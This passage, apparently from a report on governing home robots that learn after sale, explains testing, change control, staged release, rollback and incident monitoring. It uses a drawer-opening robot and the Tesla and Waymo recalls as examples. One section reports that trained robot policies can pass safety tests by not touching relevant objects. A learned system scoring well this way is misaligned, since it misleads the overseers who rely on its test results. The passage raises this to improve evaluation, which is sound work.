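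Testing on situations from the training data is the easiest way to get a good result. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports strong correlations between simulated and real-robot results on all four of its tasks, but the 20 starting positions for each task came from the same distribution as the simulator's training data. This is a fair check that a simulator works at all, but it gives little evidence of how well it would work in an unfamiliar kitchen. In Peng and colleagues' clutter test, moving or recolouring objects raised the number of unsafe attempts on the real arm from 4 to 53.

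Average scores can hide both rare failures and unsafe successes. Suppose the drawer robot fails ten times in 10,000 trials, a rate of 0.1%. If all ten happened in the 50 trials with a child-sized dummy, it failed in 20% of the trials that mattered most. Tests also need to check whether completed tasks were done safely. Peng and colleagues found that 6% to 21% of their trained policies' successful attempts in simulation broke a safety rule.

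A robot can also pass a safety test by doing nothing. Before Peng and colleagues trained three policies on the tasks, the policies appeared safe in 78% to 83% of attempts, but in between half and four-fifths of those safe attempts, the robot never touched a relevant object. After training, one policy's overall rate of unsafe attempts rose from 17% to 37%, although it became safer in the attempts where it touched a relevant object. The drawer robot's test report should therefore give the number of attempts in which the robot reached the drawer and the share of those that were unsafe.

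A robot in the laboratory may behave differently from robots in people's homes, even with the same policy, because their calibrations, maps and worn parts differ. *Physical AI* points out that changing how often a policy issues commands, or how much of the recent past it receives as input, changes the system that the engineers evaluated. If a robot's processor slows down in a hot kitchen, for example, the policy may issue commands less often than it did in any test. Engineers should therefore test robots that have spent a year in homes, and robots calibrated to each end of the permitted range.

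If each robot learned by itself, one set of 300 trials would not be enough, because each robot would need its own set. Testing 10,000 robots this way after every nightly update would take three million trials a night.

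## Reviewing, approving and releasing an update

The version that opens and closes drawers has passed its tests, but it is still on the company's computers. Somebody has to decide whether to send it to 10,000 homes, and the company needs a way to take it back if that decision turns out to be wrong. Engineers call this procedure change control. For the drawer robot it could have eight steps:

1. The engineers write down what the robot will do differently, what they trained it on, and which of its five components changed.
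2. They go through the hazard list and record how the change affects each hazard, with the test result that supports each entry.
3. The company decides whether anyone outside it has to approve the change, and writes down why.
4. Someone who did not develop the version approves or rejects it.
5. The company signs the approved files, so that robots will accept those files and no others.
6. It tells owners what will change before the update installs.
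7. It sends the update to a small share of homes first, and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong.
8. It keeps the previous version ready, having already tested the return to it.

The hazard list takes the most work. Most of the entries for this version are new, such as fingers in the gap behind the drawer front. Later updates will be smaller, so most entries will read "no change". Reviewers should distrust those entries, because training on one task can change how the device performs another. An engineer who writes "no change" beside "child nearby" should have this month's test result with the child-sized dummy to support it.

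In the EU, whether an update needs outside approval depends on whether it is a substantial modification and whether it alters a learned safety function. *Early and accelerated access programs for medical devices in the European Union* recommends that makers of medical software decide in advance which updates need new validation or a notified body, and what their stopping and rollback rules are. This is good advice for robot makers too, because a team that writes its criteria after announcing a launch date will probably conclude that the update needs no approval, to avoid delaying the launch.

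The person who approves an update should be able to refuse without losing a bonus or annoying their manager. The company can also enforce this approval technically by splitting the signing key between the developers and the reviewer, so that the developers can't release a version alone.

### What a predetermined change control plan contains

Makers of medical devices in the United States can settle some of these questions once, rather than at every update, with a predetermined change control plan. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Significant changes therefore generally need a new submission. A December 2022 law created an exception for changes that follow a plan the FDA has already authorised.

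FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August 2025. The details below come from the December 2024 version, which has the same three-part plan and six worked scenarios that Brown and Szewczyk (2025) describe in the August version in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

**The description of modifications** lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make and the reason for each. FDA recommends a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether changes will be the same on every device or differ by hospital or patient, and whether a person takes part in making them.

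**The modification protocol** explains how the manufacturer will make and check each change, including data handling, retraining, testing, and the update itself. The manufacturer has to set the pass mark beforehand and compare the new version with both the original device and the last version. For a device that learns, the comparison with the original matters most because it would expose the slow creep described earlier. Where software drives hardware, the tests have to include the effect on the hardware. The protocol should also state that if a change fails its tests and the manufacturer can't resolve the problem, the manufacturer will record the failure and not make the change.

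In the **impact assessment**, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change individually, then considers how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect is. For the drawer robot, the manufacturer would consider open drawers and hot pans together at this stage.

FDA authorises the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make any change listed in the plan without asking FDA again, provided it follows the protocol exactly and documents the change. Departing from the plan generally puts the device in breach of the law, and FDA can seek to have it seized. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new submission.

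### What falls outside a plan

Every change must keep the device within its intended use, and in general within the conditions and patients that FDA authorised it for. FDA's hypothetical examples show where the line runs:

| Device | Inside the plan | Outside the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms without losing sensitivity beyond a set margin | Predicting that a patient will become unstable before it happens |
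| Skin lesion software for doctors | Running on other phones whose cameras meet a minimum specification | Using heat images, or giving results directly to patients |
| Ventilator advice software | Retraining for one group of patients at particular hospitals | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol |
| Feeding tube software | Better detection of misplaced tubes, and use with more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung |

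In the strictest example, FDA authorised a ventilator manufacturer's planned change, but the manufacturer could not carry out the test as written, so it needs a new submission.

The intensive care example is the closest to a learned action. The company retrains its model to improve sensitivity and unexpectedly finds that the new version can also predict trouble in advance. FDA requires a new submission before the company can claim that the monitor makes such predictions. This may be enough for the monitor, since doctors would have little reason to use a prediction they haven't been told about. But a robot that has unexpectedly learned to open drawers may open one whether or not the company advertises the skill, so its manufacturer would have to block the action or withhold that version.

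### Changes that the device makes by itself

FDA allows a plan to include automatic changes, which software makes without human input, review or decision. The guidance expressly covers continuous learning, and a device could in principle update all the time. But FDA promises only to consider such plans. It notes that they are more complex, suggests that manufacturers set limits on automatic updates, and encourages them to discuss such plans with the agency first.

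At a meeting in November 2024, Jessica Paulsen of FDA said the agency had not yet authorised any AI device that adapts in use, Healthcare Dive reported. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on governing medical AI, still describes devices on the market as generally locked after authorisation. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* states that, legally, a plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning".

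*Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (August 2026), from IMDRF, an international forum of medical device regulators, warns that some countries may not allow changes specific to one hospital or patient, and that some don't accept such plans at all. It also calls for manufacturers to keep monitoring the changes as they accumulate.

### How many devices have a plan

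Few manufacturers have used predetermined change control plans so far. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Dabek and colleagues consider this a possible missed opportunity and suspect there are barriers that nobody has identified yet. One likely barrier is that a company has to predict which changes it will want to make.

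The public documents were often incomplete. They included a list of changes for 90% of the plans, a protocol for 83% and an impact assessment for 72%. FDA will have seen more, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the device may see only the public documents.

Radiology has the clearest data on what companies plan to change. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology AI devices with such plans by April 2026, 22 of them cleared in 2025. Most of the planned changes were retraining on new data, working with more equipment, and optimising the algorithm. All three improve or extend something the device already does. None of the public summaries specified how much performance drift would trigger retraining.

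Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has been through an update of this kind, described in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. The developers ensured that no patient's data appeared in more than one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that the new version did not perform worse than the old one by more than a set margin in any subgroup. This procedure is convincing for a device that has one task and a measurable right answer.

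### Could a robot have such a plan?

A plan that lists changes in advance can't cover everything a home robot might learn. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* raises the same objection to an EU proposal for such plans in medicine, because they only help with changes the manufacturer can anticipate, and makers of innovative AI often can't anticipate them. The EU's AI Act already exempts some predetermined changes, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law doesn't specify how much detail is required in describing them.

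Within medicine, surgical technology is the closest comparison to a moving robot. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, supports plans for surgical technology that learns and warns of bottlenecks without them. But the improvements it mentions are refinements, better performance and safety enhancements, which are different from a surgical robot learning an operation nobody had planned.

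The skin lesion example suggests a partial solution. FDA accepts any phone whose camera meets the minimum specification, including phones that didn't exist when it authorised the plan. A robot maker could similarly define a class of drawers by handle height, weight and the force needed to open them, and let the robot learn to handle new ones within that class.

This works for objects because engineers can measure the features that make a drawer dangerous and test the extremes. It works badly for actions because the hazards come from what the action does. A limit such as "any movement below 0.2 metres per second" still allows a device to turn on a stove. For each new kind of action, someone has to think through its hazards before anyone can write the test.

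A plan can also require part of a device to stay unchanged. According to IntuitionLabs, the plan for UpDoc's insulin software allows updates to the algorithm and interface only if they preserve the fixed logic that calculates the dose. In the drawer robot, the equivalent would be the safety controller.

For the drawer robot, then, the first version that opens drawers should go through a full new assessment. Once it has done so, a plan could cover later improvements. One permitted change might read:

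> The manufacturer may retrain the policy on recordings from customers' homes so that the robot closes kitchen drawers with less force. This covers drawers that weigh up to 6 kg when full, with handles 40 to 100 cm above the floor. The robot's hand must move no faster than 0.2 metres per second, and the robot must stop each drawer 3 cm before it closes. Before release, the new version must pass 3,000 trials with a dummy hand in the gap, press no harder on the dummy hand than the first approved drawer version did, and stay within the agreed margin on every protected behaviour. If it fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release it.

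And a forbidden one:

> No release under this plan may allow the robot's hand to reach past the front panel of a drawer, whether engineers intended the motion or the policy learned it. Taking objects out of drawers requires a new risk assessment.

The permitted change is specified almost entirely in numbers, so an outsider could check it without trusting the manufacturer's judgement. The prohibition covers changes that training causes by accident as well as deliberate ones, and the safety controller can enforce it.

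This plan would not need authorisation in the United States, where home robots need no general approval before sale. In the EU, it would help show what the manufacturer had foreseen, but the Machinery Regulation offers no exemption for having one. A manufacturer could still publish its plan and pay an independent laboratory to check each release against it.

### What the rules for cars and remote updates add

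Car makers have sent software updates to vehicles after sale for years. In countries that apply the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), they must have an approved system for managing updates as well as approval for the vehicle type. According to UL Solutions, a testing company, the system must identify which vehicles need an update, check that the update is compatible with each vehicle's configuration, and determine whether it affects the vehicle's approval. The regulation also requires manufacturers to tell users about updates.

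If a wireless update fails or stops halfway, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. A robot needs more than this, because a policy can install correctly and still make the robot slam drawers, which a requirement about failed updates would not prevent.

UL's *Standard for Safety for Remote Software Updates* (2018), or UL 5500, applies to many kinds of product, and CPSC's *Internet of Things (IoT) / Connected Products* lists it among the agency's voluntary standards. It covers remote updates to software that affects safety, and whether the hardware can run them safely. According to an outline by the blogger malavd, its subjects include connecting to the device, authenticating the update and checking that it arrives intact. It does not cover how the software is developed, so a company could follow the standard and still deliver a badly trained policy.

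| | FDA's change control plans | UN Regulation No. 156 | UL 5500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who uses it** | Makers of medical devices, if they choose to | Makers of road and farm vehicles, where countries apply it | Any manufacturer, usually voluntarily |
| **What it mainly controls** | Which changes are allowed, and how to test them | Whether an update fits the vehicle and its approval, and how it installs | Whether a remote update arrives and installs safely |
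| **Does it cover fleet learning?** | Yes, for changes listed in the plan | Yes, once the manufacturer sends an update | The delivery, if the software affects safety |
| **Does it cover on-device learning?** | In principle, within agreed boundaries | Apparently not | No |

The vehicle regulation defines a software update as a package that upgrades software to a new version. A car that adjusted its own driving overnight would receive no package, so its changes would not trigger the update checks. The car would still have to match its approval, so skipping those checks would not make the learning legal. UL 5500 has the same gap because it covers remote updates, and a robot that learns by itself receives nothing remotely.

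UL Solutions' *UL RP 1499 Software Update* describes a recommended practice for updates that add features to household appliances such as washing machines and dishwashers. The practice is meant to reduce systematic faults and give manufacturers a reliable way to deploy these updates. This is much closer to the case of the drawer robot, though here too the manufacturer delivers the new feature.

The drawer robot's manufacturer could sensibly borrow the list of permitted changes from medicine, the record of which version suits which machine from cars, and the delivery checks from UL 5500. None of these sources specifies how many homes should get the update first.

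### Working out a staged release

Suppose the manufacturer sends the drawer version to 100 homes for a week. At 20 uses a day, they produce 14,000 drawer uses. Suppose also that the version has a fault that makes the robot press on someone's hand once in every 10,000 uses. The expected number of failures is

14,000 × 1/10,000 = 1.4,

and the chance of seeing none at all is about

e^(−1.4) = 25%.

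So a company that releases the update to everyone after one week without a failure would miss this fault a quarter of the time. The fault would then cause about 20 failures a day across the fleet.

A second stage of 1,000 other homes adds 140,000 uses in a week. The expected number of failures rises to 14, and the chance of seeing none falls below one in a million. The second stage therefore almost always catches the fault. It is much less effective against rarer ones:

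| Failure rate | Chance of no failure in 100 homes | Chance of no failure in 1,000 homes | Chance of no failure in either stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 25% | Under 1 in a million | Under 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 87% | 25% | 21% |
| 1 in a million | 99% | 87% | 86% |

If neither stage produces a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 51,000. Across the whole fleet, that would still allow nearly four failures a day, compared with about 43 after the first stage alone. To lower the bound to one failure a week this way, the manufacturer would have to run the second stage for more than half a year.

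The extra homes also bring more kinds of kitchen. Suppose one kitchen in 200 has a drawer that the robot always handles dangerously. A random sample of 100 homes has a 61% chance of including no such kitchen, while a sample of 1,000 has a 0.7% chance. Running the robots in the first 100 homes for ten weeks would produce as many drawer uses as the second stage, but the robots would keep opening the same drawers.

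This assumes that the manufacturer notices every failure. If owners report only half of the failures and the robot's logs don't record the rest, the manufacturer will see an average of 0.7 failures in the first stage, and the chance of seeing none rises to 50%. Volunteers who like trying new software may also have fewer small children than other customers, so the manufacturer should pick homes at random from those whose owners agree, and make sure that enough of them have small children.

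Releasing an update in stages lets the company stop early, so it needs to decide beforehand what will make it stop. One hand pressed in a drawer should be enough, even if the engineers think it was bad luck. In a stage of 1,000 homes, the example fault causes about two failures a day. If the company takes two days after the first failure to recognise it and stop the release, there will be about five failures. The same delay in a release to all 10,000 homes would lead to about 41.

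Staging delays a fix by two weeks, on top of the time review takes. If a fault is already injuring people every day, the manufacturer should still disable the skill first and then stage the fix.

### Telling the people who live with it

Owners in the first 100 homes should know that they are the first to receive the update and what changes they will see. The robot will open drawers, wait for hands to move away, and leave a small gap when it closes a drawer. If an update shortens a pause that people have come to rely on, the notice should begin with that change.

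Among the medical devices in Dabek and colleagues' study whose plans described how to notify users, 70% used the labelling or instructions, 33% a message on the device, 30% direct correspondence and 18% release notes. More than half used at least two methods. A hospital may employ someone to read revised instructions, but a family probably won't read a new manual for a robot it already owns. A short message that the owner has to confirm before the new skill works would be better. The robot could also announce drawer movements for the first few weeks, which would help visitors and children too.

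FDA asks manufacturers whether users will be able to read about an update before installing it, or refuse it. Letting owners refuse a new skill makes sense, but it is harder to let them refuse a safety fix. Refusals can also leave the manufacturer with more old versions to support. The drawer robot's manufacturer could let owners turn off the drawer skill and still install the rest of the update, including any safety fixes.

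### A rollback that works

Rollback returns robots to their earlier software, and a company may not discover that rollback fails until it urgently needs it. FDA's guidance has only one question about whether the manufacturer will have criteria or a plan for resetting devices, "if applicable", and this always applies to a robot with an arm.

The simplest method is to keep two complete versions on each robot. The robot installs the new version in a second storage area, leaves the old one untouched, and switches back to it on command or if the new version doesn't start. This takes twice the storage, about 20 gigabytes for the five-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier, which is cheap compared with a robot arm.

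The counter that prevents robots from loading old, faulty versions can also prevent the manufacturer from undoing a bad update. If the update raises the counter as soon as it installs, the robot will reject the earlier version. The manufacturer should raise the counter only after the full release has gone well, or sign the old files again under a new version number.

Restoring an earlier policy may not restore the robot's earlier behaviour. If the newer version saved drawer positions in a new format, the older one may misread them. The older policy may also not suit a calibration change made since it was replaced. The manufacturer therefore has to restore or convert everything that affects movement, then test the result as if it were a new release. Rolling back the software also doesn't change what owners expect the robot to do. An owner who has had three weeks to get used to the robot closing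 drawers may still leave one open for it, and a child may climb on it.

Before the first stage, engineers should practise the rollback on robots that have spent a year in homes, including when the power is cut halfway through and when a robot is holding something. A robot holding a hot pan should put it down before it restarts. If 2% of a 10,000-robot fleet is switched off or offline during a rollback, 200 robots will still have the bad version. Each should check for a withdrawal notice before it next moves its arm, and if it can't connect, it can leave drawers alone until it does. If a robot never reconnects, contacting its owner becomes part of a recall.

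With on-device learning, the manufacturer has no common earlier version to restore. Each robot would need its own saved copies, and the manufacturer would have to work out which night the dangerous behavior began. Restoring too old a copy would also erase useful adaptations, such as a correction for a worn joint.

### How review turns into routine approval

Under a predetermined plan, the regulator examines the rules once, and the manufacturer then applies them to each release itself. That makes the manufacturer's internal reviewer very important, but reviews can gradually become less careful without anyone intending it. After fifty good releases in a row, the reviewer comes to expect the next one to be good too. Approving it is also easier than questioning it, because every question delays a launch and annoys a colleague. The reviewer sees the effects of a refusal that day, while a bad approval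 may never be discovered.

The decay is easier to see in the records than by asking the reviewer, who may honestly believe nothing has changed. These are reasonable things for an assessor to look for, though they come from the logic of the procedure and not from a study of robot makers:

- Reviews get shorter, but the updates do not get smaller.
- The hazard assessments repeat the same sentences, sometimes with the previous version's number still in them.
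- The reviewer reads a summary by the developers and no longer opens the test recordings.
- More and more releases use the emergency route, which skips a stage.
- Engineers classify failed tests as equipment faults and run them again.
- The new version is always compared with the last one and never with the original.

Repeating a failed test is particularly dangerous because it is sometimes justified, which makes an unjustified repeat easier to excuse. FDA allows a manufacturer to test again if it finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a broken sensor. But if the team finds excuses to run the test three times, a bad version with a 5% chance of passing each time has a 14% chance of passing at least once. Before each retest, someone other than the developers should decide whether the reason for it is valid.

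A company can also learn from how often its reviewer refuses a release. Suppose one release in 13 contains a serious mistake, the rate at which a two-week review was worth its delay in the earlier example. If the reviewer caught every serious mistake, the chance of a year of 52 weekly releases without a refusal would be only about 1.6%. A year without one means either that the developers make serious mistakes much less often than that or that the reviewer is missing them, and the company can't tell which from the approvals.

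A company can test its review process by planting faults. A few times a year, someone outside the development team prepares a version with a known defect, such as a shorter pause for children, and puts it through the normal review. The company signs these versions with a key that customers' robots don't accept, so a version can't be installed on them even if the reviewer misses the defect. A reviewer who catches half of the planted faults on average has about a 3% chance of catching five out of five. The faults should vary, or the reviewer will learn to look only for shortened pauses.

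Releasing fewer updates probably helps more than reminding reviewers to concentrate. If the drawer robot's manufacturer trains a new policy every week but releases one a month, the reviewer has four times as long for each decision. Software can check items such as peak force and signatures, and block any version that fails. The reviewer can then spend the time on what the tests don't cover: whether the description is accurate, whether the robot does anything in the recordings that nobody mentioned, and who could be standing next to it when it does.

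## Watching devices in use and withdrawing a bad change

Suppose all 10,000 drawer robots have had the new version for a month when an owner reports that her robot shut a drawer on her son's fingers. The manufacturer has to find out why, work out whether other robots could do the same, and withdraw the change if they could. How well it can do this depends largely on what the robot was already recording when the accident happened.

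### What an incident record has to contain

| What the robot records | What it helps an investigator find out |
|---|---|
| **Model version**, with a hash of every file that affects movement | Which policy was running, and which other homes have it |
| **Memory, settings and calibration** at that moment | Whether this robot differed from others with the same version |
| **Sensor data** from shortly before and after | Whether the boy's hand was visible, and how hard the drawer pressed on it |
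| **The action it chose**, including the task, the policy's commands and the random numbers behind them | Whether the policy commanded a hard push |
| **Any safety stop or correction**, with its cause and timing | Whether the fixed limits worked, and whether they acted too late |

The record should include both the commands and the resulting movement. If the policy commanded a gentle push and the drawer slammed anyway, engineers should check the motors or the calibration. If it commanded a hard push, they should check the training. The record should also include the random numbers the policy used, because replaying the same scene without them may produce a different push.

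The sensors also need to share a clock. A hand moving at 0.2 metres per second covers 2 cm in a tenth of a second, so a small timing error could make it look as if the boy put his fingers in the gap after the robot had started to push. The EU's recording rule for machines covers safety-related decisions by software that performs safety functions, so a manufacturer could comply and still record little of this data.

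### When the robot no longer does what it did

With fleet learning, the manufacturer can load the same version, memory and settings onto a laboratory robot and try the drawer again, but with on-device learning, the policy that hurt the boy may have changed by the next morning, possibly because of the accident itself. A drawer that stops against a hand doesn't close, so the robot records a failed attempt and adjusts. It might learn to push harder, or it might learn to push more gently, in which case the investigator tests a safer robot than the one that caused the injury.

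The robot should therefore stop learning as soon as it detects a possible injury or the owner reports one, and keep its current state until someone has copied it. It also needs to keep older copies, because an injury may be discovered late. If on-device training changed only 300 million parameters, as in Wang and colleagues' system, each night's copy would take about 0.6 gigabytes, and 30 nights would take 18 gigabytes. That is a manageable amount of storage, but if a family reported an injury after six weeks, the copy from the time of the injury would already have been deleted.

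### The privacy cost

A video record detailed enough to help investigate a kitchen accident also captures the family's private life. Three cameras that each produce 5 megabits a second would generate about 6.8 gigabytes of video an hour, which could include children, visitors and letters on the table. Logging the position, speed and effort of seven robot joints 500 times a second would take only about 150 megabytes an hour. The joint data would show how hard the robot pushed, but not whether anyone's fingers were in the way.

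A reasonable compromise is for the robot to keep the last minute of video in encrypted storage, overwriting it continuously and saving it only after a safety stop, an unusual force or a request from the owner. This is much better for privacy than continuous recording, though every false trigger still saves a minute of video from someone's home. The joint data can stay on the robot for longer.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation applies when the manufacturer handles recordings of identifiable people, including visitors who never consented. The manufacturer may collect only what it needs for a stated purpose. If it collects recordings to investigate an injury, it needs a separate justification to train the next version on them.

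If the owner can delete every recording to protect their privacy, a guest whose hand was in the drawer could lose evidence they need. After a suspected injury, the robot could instead lock the clip for a few months. During that time, nobody could delete it, and watching it would require the owner's consent or a court order.

### Monitoring for drift

The manufacturer also wants to notice a bad change before it hurts anyone. It can keep tracking the warning signs described earlier, such as peak force and missed pauses, and compare them with measurements from the version it assessed.

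A method from factory quality control, the cumulative sum, is good at finding slow changes. Suppose the assessed robot pulled with 10 newtons on average, and its daily average varies by about 0.5 newtons for no particular reason. Each day, the software updates a running total:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + today's average − 10 − 0.25)

The 0.25 is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm goes off when the total passes 2.5. A robot that learns to pull half a percent harder each night would set off the alarm after about 15 days, when it was pulling only 8% harder than it should. Without the alarm, the robot would keep pulling harder for about nine months, until the clutch stopped it.

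With these settings, a robot that hasn't changed would cause a false alarm about once every 930 days. That is fine for one robot, but a fleet of 10,000 would produce about 11 false alarms a day. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but delay detection of real drift.

The method also has to measure the right thing. A fault that appears only when a child is near, for example, will barely change the daily average.

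### Delta management, an untested proposal

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, a draft from the company Wybe Labs, propose a broader scheme called delta management. It treats safety after sale as a distance between the device now and the device that somebody certified:

Δ(t) = d(S(t), B)

Here S(t) is the device's state at time *t*, and B is the whole region of states the certificate covers, so the distance is zero anywhere inside B. If the assessment covered pulls between 5 and 30 newtons, a pull of 20 newtons gives a Δ of 0 and a pull of 38 newtons gives a Δ of 8. A real device has no single number like this, as Eide and Holt acknowledge, so the manufacturer would monitor several indirect measures and decide in advance which readings will trigger a full reassessment.

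The most useful idea in the draft is to distinguish a changed device from a changed environment. If the robot has started to pull harder in the same kitchen, the device has changed, and the response is to restrict what it may do, re-evaluate it or withdraw its permission to operate. If the robot is the same but its owner has fitted 9 kg drawers instead of the 6 kg ones in the assessment, the original tests no longer cover its conditions. The response is to test the robot under the new conditions or revise the conditions in which it may work.

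Knowing whether the robot or its kitchen has changed would keep engineers from retraining a robot that has nothing wrong with it. The difference matters less to the family, because the robot's use is restricted either way: it should leave heavier drawers alone until they have been tested, which takes weeks. Both can also change, as when a robot learns to pull harder because the new drawers are heavier. The logs then have to show which change came first.

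Other parts of the scheme fit the drawer robot well:

- Permission shrinks automatically when a confirmed measurement crosses a threshold, but only people can expand it. An unexpectedly good score may mean that the tasks got easier, or that something nobody measures got worse.
- A single bad score doesn't count until a repeat or a check of the sensor confirms it. Collisions and excessive force are exempt from this and trigger a response at once.
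- Withdrawing permission is different from stopping. A robot that is moving a patient, or a hot pan, should first reach a safe position.
- Any confirmed failure becomes a compulsory test for later versions.
- A suspended device has a defined way back, starting with a period in which a person confirms each action. Otherwise operators would have a reason to hide problems.

Nobody has tried the scheme on a real or simulated robot, which Eide and Holt call the draft's most important gap. The draft also has no thresholds, no measured false alarm rates and no complete formula for combining different kinds of change into one distance. Eide and Holt present the scheme as a way to meet the AI Act's rules on monitoring after sale, but those rules no longer apply directly to machinery. The draft is best used as a checklist for designing a monitoring system, since it doesn't show that one works.

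### Why a good alarm is nearly always wrong

Suppose the manufacturer builds an alarm for the moment when a drawer presses on someone's hand. It detects 99% of real events and goes off by mistake in only 1% of ordinary uses. If a real event occurs once in 10,000 uses, the fleet's 200,000 daily uses include 20 events and 199,980 ordinary uses:

- real alarms: 20 × 0.99 = 19.8
- false alarms: 199,980 × 0.01 ≈ 2,000
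- share of alarms that are right: 19.8 / 2,020 ≈ 1%

About 99 alarms in 100 are therefore false, even though the alarm is 99% accurate in both senses. Real events are so rare that a small error rate on ordinary uses swamps them. Eide and Holt reach the same conclusion about rules that combine several warning signs, and argue that unreliable alarms should trigger cheap responses. The costs for the drawer fleet bear this out:

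| Response to every alarm | What it would cost | Is one alarm enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Reopen the drawer a few centimetres and check again | About 2,020 short delays a day | Yes |
| Save a minute of video on the robot | About 73 false clips per home each year | Yes, if the clips stay on the robot and expire |
| Have an employee watch the clip | 168 hours of work a day at five minutes each | No, but staff could watch a sample |
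| Disable the drawer skill until a technician visits | Three-quarters of the fleet disabled within a week | No |
| Withdraw the update from every home | The first alarm would probably come within minutes | No |

The manufacturer can make an alarm more informative by using it only in dangerous situations. Suppose, as before, that a hand is in the gap in one of every 1,000 uses, and that all real events happen during those uses. If one in ten of those uses is a real event, 92% of the same alarm's alerts would be correct. However, this requires a reliable way to detect a hand in the gap, and a robot that could do that would probably have fewer accidents in the first place.

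A second alarm of the same quality also helps. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, then when both go off together, they are right about half the time. Two alarms that use the same camera will tend to make the same mistakes, so the second should measure something else, such as how hard the motors are working.

Even when most alarms are false, their daily total can reveal a large increase in real events. If real events became ten times as common, the total would rise from about 2,020 to 2,200. Chance alone moves it by about 45 in either direction, so the manufacturer would notice the increase within a day. If real events only doubled, the total would rise by 20, too little to notice in a day. The manufacturer would need at least a month of data, and the number of false alarms might well change during that time for another reason, such as Christmas decorations hanging from the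 handles.

### Updates that manufacturers had to withdraw

The best public records of bad updates come from cars, because carmakers must file recall reports with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator.

Tesla released an update on 23 October 2021 to drivers testing its driver-assistance software. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), customers began to report false collision warnings and unexpected emergency braking the next morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that hadn't installed it. On others, it turned off the warnings and automatic braking, restored an earlier version, or did both. By that evening, engineers could reproduce the fault. Two chips lost contact when a car woke from standby, so the neural networks that process video ran irregularly and could miscalculate the speed of other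 vehicles.

Tesla released the fix on Monday and decided on Tuesday to recall 11,704 cars. It knew of no crashes or injuries. The cause was an ordinary software fault that disturbed the neural networks, which had learned nothing new. Tesla could respond quickly because the cars ran the same release, an earlier version existed, and company records listed every affected car. On-device learning would remove these conditions. If each car had changed itself, Tesla might have had to examine the cars one at a time or recall them all.

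Waymo's school bus recall is closer to a learned action. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 driverless cars that could stop for a school bus and then drive on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The cars already had a feature that made them move if they were blocking a bus. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted other road users' behavior, and some cars began to classify themselves as blocking the bus. Neither the feature nor the prediction software had a new purpose, but the two together produced a dangerous action.

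Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the behaviour in October, after noticing that cars were passing school buses more often. The fix reached all the cars between 5 and 17 November. No collision resulted, but police issued 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault.

The filing confirms that an update caused the behaviour, but it doesn't specify whether the new prediction method came from training or whether data from cars in use had shaped it. Learning after sale is therefore possible but unconfirmed, although people sometimes cite this case as a recall of learned driving behaviour.

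Media reports of the problem also led NHTSA to open its own inquiry on 17 October, according to its *Investigation PE25013* (2025). The fix may have been incomplete, since CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports another incident on 1 December.

Tesla heard about its fault within a day, while Waymo needed weeks to identify the behaviour. One likely reason is that a driver notices when her car brakes for no reason, while a passenger in a driverless car may not notice that it has passed a bus illegally. Home robots will have both obvious faults and faults that are easy to miss. An owner will soon complain if the robot can't open a drawer, but may never connect a drawer the robot left open with a child who climbed on the drawer an hour later.

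The other recalls have ordinary or unstated causes:

- **Tesla's rolling stops.** An October 2020 update introduced a function that let cars pass some stop signs slowly without stopping. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V037*, Tesla decided to disable it in January 2022, after two meetings with the regulator. This was a deliberate design choice, and it took 15 months to reverse.
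- **Waymo and flooded roads.** In April 2026, an empty car slowed for floodwater on a 40 mph road but kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive the same day, before it had a permanent fix. The filing doesn't mention learning after sale.
- **Waymo and construction zones.** Cars drove past closure signs into motorway works in Phoenix in April 2026. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had made changes, but in May seven cars entered works around San Francisco. It restricted motorway driving again and updated the software in June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). This filing doesn't mention learning after sale either.
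- **Husqvarna's robot lawnmowers.** The hazard was fire, and the remedy included a software update that the company sent to the mowers, as CPSC's *Husqvarna Recalls All Wheel Drive Robotic Lawnmowers Due to Fire Hazard* describes. This was an ordinary fault.

Waymo's restrictions suggest a good first response for the drawer robot. The manufacturer can turn off drawer closing in every home within hours and then investigate, whereas rolling back the update would also remove its other fixes. The construction cases show the risk of turning drawer closing back on too early. Waymo's first changes dealt with closures it could know about in advance, but in the May failures its cars entered construction zones in a different way.

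### Robot injuries in 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent injuries reported in the press happened at robot shows in China. The accounts come from news reports and incident databases, not technical investigations.

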